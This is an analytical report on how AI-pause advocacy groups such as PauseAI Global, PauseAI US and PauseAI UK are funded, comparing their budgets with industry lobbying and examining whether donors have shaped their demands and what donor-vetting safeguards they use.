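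Irreplaceable, another campaign that wants a pause, offered its organisers $2,000 a week, or about $50 an hour, which gives a rough check on the hourly value. At that rate, the middle case would be worth about $2.2 million. But the rate is for people who can lead others, which most volunteers don't do.

Adding this time narrows the gap with the industry but doesn't come close to closing it. The middle case equals about 24 full-time workers. Even the high case is worth less than Meta spent on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026.

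Volunteers and professional lobbyists aren't good substitutes for each other. A lobbyist can suggest wording for an amendment and knows which aide will read it, and few weekend volunteers can do the same. But when a volunteer writes to her own representative, the letter is evidence that a voter cares, which a company cannot get by hiring another lobbyist.

### Rich or outspent

Leading the Future describes its opponents as a "vast force", but Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO in October 2026 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Both can cite real figures because they are counting different people.

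| Safety or pro-regulation side | Industry side | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US's lobbying ceiling for half a year: $44,000 | Five companies' federal lobbying, January to June 2026: $33.9 million | Industry, about 770 times |
| Public First's midterm spending: over $63 million | Leading the Future's: at least $54 million | Pro-regulation side, about 1.2 times |
| Public First's midterm spending: over $63 million | Leading the Future's spending plus all $65 million that Meta set aside: about $119 million | Industry, up to 1.9 times |
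| AI safety grants in 2025: about $554 million | AI-related federal lobbying in 2025: almost $130 million | Safety side, about 4.3 times |

Steinhauser's statement is false if it covers every campaign for AI rules. Public First had already claimed more than $80 million when he made it, and POGO itself notes that some AI companies favour more oversight. The statement would be close to true if it covered only money for a halt, since the pause groups' entire annual budget is less than 2 per cent of what Public First says it spent on the midterms.

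The last row is the critics' best evidence, but it is also the weakest comparison in the table. The $554 million is an estimate of what philanthropies gave for AI safety, most of it for research and training, while the $130 million paid only for persuasion. It would be fairer to compare grants for safety research with companies' research budgets. Still, critics can fairly point out that research grants pay for many of the experts legislators hear from, and that the companies' opponents have substantial funding.

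Describing PauseAI as the public face of a half-billion-dollar movement wrongly implies that the group can draw on that money. Coefficient Giving, which is not known to fund pause groups, supplied most of the $554 million. The activists make the opposite mistake when they present the whole field as poor. MIRI, which also wants an international halt, was recommended for $1.6 million in 2025, nearly four times PauseAI US's budget.

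The 2026 grants change the pause groups' financial position relative to other safety organisations much more than relative to the industry. If PauseAI Global spent the whole $1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in one year, its budget that year would be more than seven times its annual average to date. Meta spent $1.5 million on federal lobbying every 23 days in the second quarter of 2026.

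## Does funding change what the groups say?

Grants that are tiny compared with the industry's budgets can still pay most of a pause group's salaries, so its donors could have a lot of influence over what it says. PauseAI's demands have changed less since 2023 than this would suggest. It stopped asking individual countries to pause on their own around the time its first large grant arrived, but most of its other positions are older than the grant. PauseAI US does not seem to have become gentler. PauseAI UK is harder to judge because it lets donors stay anonymous to the public.

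### Influence or selection

A foundation that wants a pause will look for people who already campaign for one, so agreement between a group and its funder doesn't show that the money changed anything. PauseAI took its name from the Future of Life Institute's open letter two years before it received the institute's 2025 grant, so the money cannot explain why they agree.

A before-and-after comparison can help to separate influence from selection. A researcher would write down a group's demands, targets and tactics before the money came, do the same afterwards, and repeat the exercise for a similar group that received nothing. Suppose two groups both demand a pause in 2024, and a foundation funds one of them in 2025. By 2026 there are four possible results:

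| | Unfunded group still demands a pause | Unfunded group now asks only for audits |
|---|---|---|
| **Funded group still demands a pause** | The foundation probably chose a group that agreed with it | The money may have helped the funded group to hold firm |
| **Funded group now asks only for audits** | The money is a likely cause | Something that affected both groups is a likelier cause |

A group may tone itself down when it applies for a grant, before any money arrives, so a comparison of its statements has to start before the application. PauseAI Global was applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in late 2024, so its 2023 documents are the safest starting point.

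The available groups make poor comparisons. PauseAI US had some foundation money before its 2026 grant, since Elmore had already named the Future of Life Institute as one of her funders. Stop AI has no known foundation grants, but it has replaced its founders, which could change its behaviour as much as a grant could.

### PauseAI's demands since 2023

| Date | Main demand | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
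| May 2023 | A summit on AI risk, and a pause until governments are prepared | Governments, especially the EU |
| June 2023 | A British pause, as an example to other countries | The British prime minister |
| October 2023 | A ban on creating superintelligent AI | People attending the first AI Safety Summit |
| October 2024 | A pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Every country, starting with the United States |
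| February 2025 | A temporary pause on training the most powerful general systems | Every country, starting with the United States |
| February 2026 | Public support for a pause "in principle" | The heads of AI companies |
| June 2026 | A binding international treaty | Governments acting together |

The clearest change is in PauseAI's position on countries acting alone. In June 2023 it quoted protesters who thought a global pause would be "far more likely if we implement a national one first" (PauseAI, 2023). In its October 2024 proposal, it wrote that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now" (PauseAI, 2024), and it kept that sentence in the version of 4 February 2025 (PauseAI, 2025). By June 2026 the group was describing its demand as a treaty, "never a unilateral pause".

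The Future of Life Institute's grant arrived between those last two dates, so, judging by timing, it could have influenced PauseAI. But PauseAI's own explanation is plausible. It worried that opponents would sum up its position as "West pauses, China wins", and a demand for a treaty answers that criticism better. It had also doubted national pauses from the start, arguing before its first protest that countries have reasons not to pause first and therefore need a summit (PauseAI, 2023). There is no sign that the institute objected to national pauses.

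The detailed terms of PauseAI's demand barely changed when it removed GPT-4 from the headline, though the removal looks like a retreat. Both versions covered any model with more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. The older version also covered models likely to be more capable than GPT-4. The newer one instead covered models likely to score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which GPT-4 had scored about the same. PauseAI made the change no more than five weeks into 2025, so the institute's money had only just arrived, if it had arrived at all.

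The demand that chief executives support a pause in principle is the mildest in the table, because they would have to pause only if every competitor also did and independent auditors checked. In its press release for the London march, PauseAI (2026) presented the demand as a first step towards binding regulation. A donor who disliked confrontation might well prefer it to a call for a ban.

The call for a pause in principle is older than the grant, though. In the invitation to the march, PauseAI said it first made that call two years before Demis Hassabis agreed to such a pause, which puts it in early 2024 or before. Independent evidence of the date comes from the October 2023 protest, when PauseAI (2023) asked companies that had signed warnings about extinction to show that they would "prefer not to build it if it was a viable option".

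In another respect the group has become more demanding. According to passages quoted in a third-party database, the 5 April 2026 version of its proposal (PauseAI, 2026) would let a large enough coalition of countries veto even a safe superhuman system if they objected to its instructions or to the values its makers had given it. The group also still wanted limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving computer hardware. These limits were among its most radical ideas in 2024, and a group trimming its programme to reassure donors would probably have dropped them early.

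### Tone, targets and the law

PauseAI's refusal to break the law predates its large grants. It had a code of conduct for its first protest in May 2023, under which it asks protesters to avoid verbal and physical aggression. By 2024 the refusal had led to a split with Stop AI's founders, according to PauseAI's account in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Two years later the organisers of the London march promised to keep it legal and to liaise with the police.

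PauseAI's lawfulness probably helped it win grants, but the grants did not cause that lawfulness. This is evidence for selection and against the simplest form of channelling.

Changes in tone are harder to date. In June 2023 PauseAI's protesters spoke of "a few CEOs who acknowledge they are willing to risk humanity for their dreams". PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* describes the industry as one of the parties the group wants to bring to the table, and rejects personal attacks as unethical. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, since in 2023 PauseAI also described Microsoft as well placed to "take responsibility", and in February 2026 the march's organisers called the race to superhuman AI "breathtakingly reckless".

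The attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026 explains the essay on dialogue better than a grant does. Goldman reported that the accused man had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence. Any group in that position would have stressed its peacefulness. Stop AI, which has no known foundation money, also publicly recommitted itself to nonviolence after the attack.

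New leadership is another possible cause, but it is partly tied to funding, because the Future of Life Institute's money presumably paid for much of PauseAI Global's new staff. A funder can therefore change what a group says by paying for people who speak differently, without asking it to change its message. In Fournes's case the effect is probably small, since he had worked for PauseAI unpaid for two years before he ran it.

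The most specific accusation of influence comes from a commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. PauseAI justified the break partly by a rule against attacking people's character, which it linked to nonviolence. The commenter thought the rule made no sense on its merits and was best explained by fear of upsetting large funders. The commenter said the Survival and Flourishing Fund had refused PauseAI because the fund blocked all advocacy and anything resembling a call to violence, including jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence.

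The fund has not confirmed this, and its published grants fit the claim badly. It funded campaigning and lobbying groups in 2025 and recommended a grant to PauseAI Global in 2026. There may still have been an earlier refusal. If so, it was followed by a stricter rule about criticism and then a large grant. Influence would produce that sequence, but so would PauseAI simply becoming better run. Private correspondence between PauseAI and the fund could settle the matter, but neither side has published any.

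PauseAI also had good reasons of its own to leave. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that in PauseAI Global's place he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the group's name to do it. He is not an entirely neutral source, because he is one of the people the fund trusts to approve grants.

Funding might also affect which companies the groups target. The London march stopped at the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The reported stops did not include Anthropic, although the marchers did call on its chief executive to support a pause. Two early investors in Anthropic, Tallinn and Moskovitz, are due to become PauseAI Global's largest and third-largest donors. The march followed a cluster of offices around King's Cross, which is enough to explain the choice of stops on a single march. A better test would be to compare the number of protests at Anthropic's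 and OpenAI's offices before and after the money arrives. Another would be to check whether PauseAI still describes Tallinn as Anthropic's lead investor now that he is a donor, as it did in 2023 when it quoted his warnings about AI.

The march also combined warnings about extinction with many other complaints. One speaker, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, hardly mentioned AI, and marchers talked about data centres, water and illustrators' livelihoods, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. This resembles the Future of Life Institute's efforts to organise parents, unions and religious groups. But PauseAI was already planning alliances with artists, parents, climate activists and unions when it had about €90,000 in the bank and almost no paid staff. Its new members' interests also favour such alliances.

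### PauseAI US before and after its grant

Well before it had a large foundation grant, PauseAI US criticised Anthropic. In a September 2024 fundraising paper, the group listed Anthropic with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies "putting mankind at risk" (PauseAI US, 2024). Elmore's accusations against Open Philanthropy also grew sharper over the following year.

Holly Elmore's group has always changed its immediate demands to follow the news. In early 2024 the organisers had planned a general protest outside OpenAI, but when the company's contract with the Pentagon became public, they chose to ask OpenAI to give it up. *Holly Elmore's Shortform* calls this the "small ask". An attendee later accused Elmore of deceiving people through an error in the press release, and she admitted the error was her mistake. No known donor had asked for the change, so a narrower demand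 is not by itself a sign of outside influence.

*Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) reports that the group asked Congress in 2026 for a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI, public statements about the risk of extinction, and support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require government testing of advanced AI, which is much less than a halt. The writer was pleasantly surprised to find the group more reasonable in person than its online reputation suggested. The conference apparently took place in April, a month before the Future of Life Institute published its grant, so the moderate side that supporters saw may have always been there.

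Elmore's tone online did not soften in the four months after the institute gave its $200,000. By September 2026 PauseAI Global had broken with the group's leadership, and commenters on that decision were arguing about her call for a "Nuremberg Trial" of AI company employees, which one commenter said would include safety researchers.

Her criticism of Anthropic and Open Philanthropy is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. Criticising Anthropic doesn't risk her standing with the institute, which refuses Anthropic's money, and she had little to lose by attacking Open Philanthropy once it had turned her down. Public criticism of the institute itself, or of Tallinn as an investor in Anthropic, would be stronger evidence. PauseAI US did cut ties with Manifund, but by then it no longer needed a sponsor.

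The institute's 2026 grant paid a group to repeat a message very close to one its movement already used, which suggests that the message did not originate with the funder. The grant's purpose emphasises not building powerful AI "until we know how to keep them safe". In October 2024 PauseAI was already proposing a pause "until we know how to build them safely", and PauseAI US had directed readers to that proposal a month earlier.

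One commenter on the split between the two groups gave a hypothetical example of direct influence, in which a funder persuades Elmore to hand the PauseAI US name to PauseAI Global, start a new organisation with a more polemical name, and be "10% more cautious about criticizing people". There is no evidence that any funder has proposed this, but a private offer would leave few traces, and outsiders would see only a friendly rebranding.

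### PauseAI UK's anonymous donors

Outsiders cannot compare what a group said before and after a donation if they don't know who gave the money or when. PauseAI UK accepts donors who are anonymous to the public, and in 2026 it published a policy on how it checks them. Miller, its director, listed those who might want to use the group: an investor who wants it to attack a rival company, an AI company seeking helpful regulation, a trader betting that AI shares will fall, another hoping that talk of dangerous AI will push them up, and a foreign state that wants Britain to hold itself back.

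The checks depend on how much a donor gives:

| Size of donation | What PauseAI UK wants to know |
|---|---|
| Above £1,000 | Name, email address and country of residence, followed by a quick search for sanctions, political office or notoriety |
| Above £10,000 | Also nationality, the name on the paying account, where the money came from, whether the donor is acting for someone else or a foreign power, whether he will stay solvent, and any major financial interest in AI |

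The lower threshold is meant to stop donors from avoiding the deeper questions by splitting a large gift into small ones. Donors don't have to declare broad holdings such as index funds. A large stake in AI does not usually disqualify a donor, but the board must ensure that such a gift is unrestricted, and the group will return the money if the donor tries to influence its strategy.

The board approves gifts before the group accepts them. Its members are Miller, Joep Meindertsma, the futurist David Wood and the AI safety researcher Jonathan Bostock. Only Miller has ever been paid for PauseAI work. The same rules apply to people and institutions that advise donors on where to give. Miller argues that a bad adviser is as dangerous as a bad donor, because some advisers can nearly always find someone to fund their recommendations. Few grantmaking rules cover advisers, although much of the money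 in AI safety follows their recommendations.

Miller considered keeping donors' identities secret from the group as well, which would seem to make influence impossible, but rejected the idea because nobody could verify the secrecy. The public would have to take the group's word that it didn't know its donors, and even the board couldn't be sure that the director didn't know. The group could also accidentally break sanctions law or later discover that OpenAI had secretly funded it.

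He gives several honest reasons for a donor to want secrecy. An employee of an AI company may fear retaliation at work. Someone who also supports political candidates may worry that the industry's super PACs will target them. Someone who funds discreet lobbying may not want the lobbyists associated with street protests. Others want privacy or want to avoid requests from other charities.

He also admits that anonymity has drawbacks. Hiding donors makes a pause look like an embarrassing opinion, when the campaign's whole purpose is to make it a normal one. There are so few possible donors that if the group revealed who had refused it, outsiders could work out who had donated by elimination. This makes it harder to get fundraising advice. He would prefer to publish every donation, but says "beggars can't be choosers" because a large fraction of the money available to the group comes only on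 condition of anonymity.

The policy is candid, and most groups of this size have nothing like it, but outsiders still have to rely on the board's word. They can't check whether donors answered truthfully, how much of the budget is anonymous, whether one person supplies most of it, or whether the group has ever returned a gift. Miller, whose salary depends on the donations, also votes on them, and the published rules don't require him to abstain.

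The thresholds are high for an organisation that costs about £100,000 a year. Eleven people giving £9,000 each could cover nearly all of that without being asked about their investments in AI. The promise to return money also gets weaker as the group spends it. PauseAI UK would spend a £50,000 gift in six months, and if the donor then started making demands, the group could only refund the gift with someone else's money.

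The policy also cannot deal with self-censorship, because the board has nothing to object to if a large donor never makes demands. Miller replies that volunteers are the best evidence of the group's sincerity, and that anyone who doubts it should come to an event and talk to them. That is good evidence about the volunteers, but they don't know who the donors are either.

### Donations from AI company employees

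PauseAI UK accepts gifts from people who work at AI companies. Miller argues that some of their jobs, such as safety work at Anthropic, may not make the problem worse, and that he has no reason to stop people with good motives from helping. Anonymity matters most for these donors, since they could lose their jobs if their gifts became public.

The amounts could become very large, especially once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares, in sales the company arranges or after a stock market listing. A thousandth of the co-founders' estimated $37.8 billion in pledges would be about $38 million, or 42 times the three main pause groups' combined annual budget. No public record shows such an increase in donations so far. Anthropic's staff have given openly to a super PAC that wants stricter AI rules, but those rules would let Anthropic continue its work. An increase at PauseAI UK might not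 appear in any public record, because its employee donors can stay anonymous.

Like Tallinn, an employee with shares would lose money from a halt but might gain from a campaign aimed only at rivals. Someone with $5 million of Anthropic shares who gave $25,000 would recover it if pressure on OpenAI raised their value by half a per cent. A small protest group is very unlikely to have that effect, so the donation would make little sense as an investment. But an employee could prefer campaigns against other companies simply because he believes his own is the careful one. If he gave PauseAI UK more than £10,000, its question about financial interests would cover his shares but not his opinion of his employer.

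The hope of such gifts could also influence a group before anyone gives. PauseAI Global's rule against attacking people's character makes it easier for AI company employees to support it, and PauseAI says it wants to make it easy for people with different views to change their minds. This approach is sensible for persuading people and would be equally sensible for raising money from them.

### Comparing the safeguards

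PauseAI Global's published donor list is the best protection against hidden influence, because anyone can compare the dates of gifts with changes in what the group says. The list does not reduce the group's reliance on those donors. Murray Blackburn Mackenzie's *MBM donations policy May 2026* (2026) shows that a small British policy organisation can name its large donors without listing everyone. The organisation names anyone who gives more than £11,180 in a year, and anyone who gives more than £500 but could not legally fund a British political party because they live abroad or cannot vote in Britain. It publishes names at about the amount where PauseAI UK begins asking its private questions.

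A regulator can provide a partial check when donors' names stay secret. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has a *Donation refusal policy* under which it tells the Charity Commission about any anonymous gift of £25,000 or more and records its checks on donors. PauseAI UK is not a charity, so it has no equivalent regulator. It could still pay an outside accountant to confirm that it had checked its donors, or publish the size of each large gift without the name, so that readers would at least know whether one person was paying for most of the organisation.

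Membership dues make a group less reliant on a few rich people, but they raise little money at first. PauseAI UK reports in its appeal that it raised about £13,000 from individuals and its own community in two months. At that rate it would raise £78,000 in a year, more than three-quarters of its budget, but fundraising appeals rarely keep up their early pace. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges also discourage reliance on a few donors by rewarding groups that find others.

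No pause group has announced a cap on any one donor's share of its income, and PauseAI Global's finances show why. Its donors other than the Future of Life Institute gave about $110,000 a year on average. If no donor could provide more than a quarter of the group's income, a single large funder could add only about $37,000, for a total of $147,000, which is half of what the group needs to keep its executive team. With three large funders, each could give $110,000, for a total of $440,000. A group that has just found its first large funder would therefore have to close under a cap, so a cap works only for groups that already have several.

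The simplest rule is to refuse money from AI companies, as the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI US do, but it also covers the least. Such rules rarely cover gifts from a company's founders, employees or investors. PauseAI US has also still invited businesses as well as individuals to sponsor its lobbying software and have their names featured, which would at least make the sponsorships public.

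PauseAI UK also regards its name as a safeguard. In its appeal, it says there are often large short-term incentives to water down the message, and it is glad to have its main demand in its name. A group called PauseAI would find it awkward to stop asking for a pause. The name gives less protection against smaller changes. PauseAI, for example, kept its name when it dropped its call for countries to act alone.
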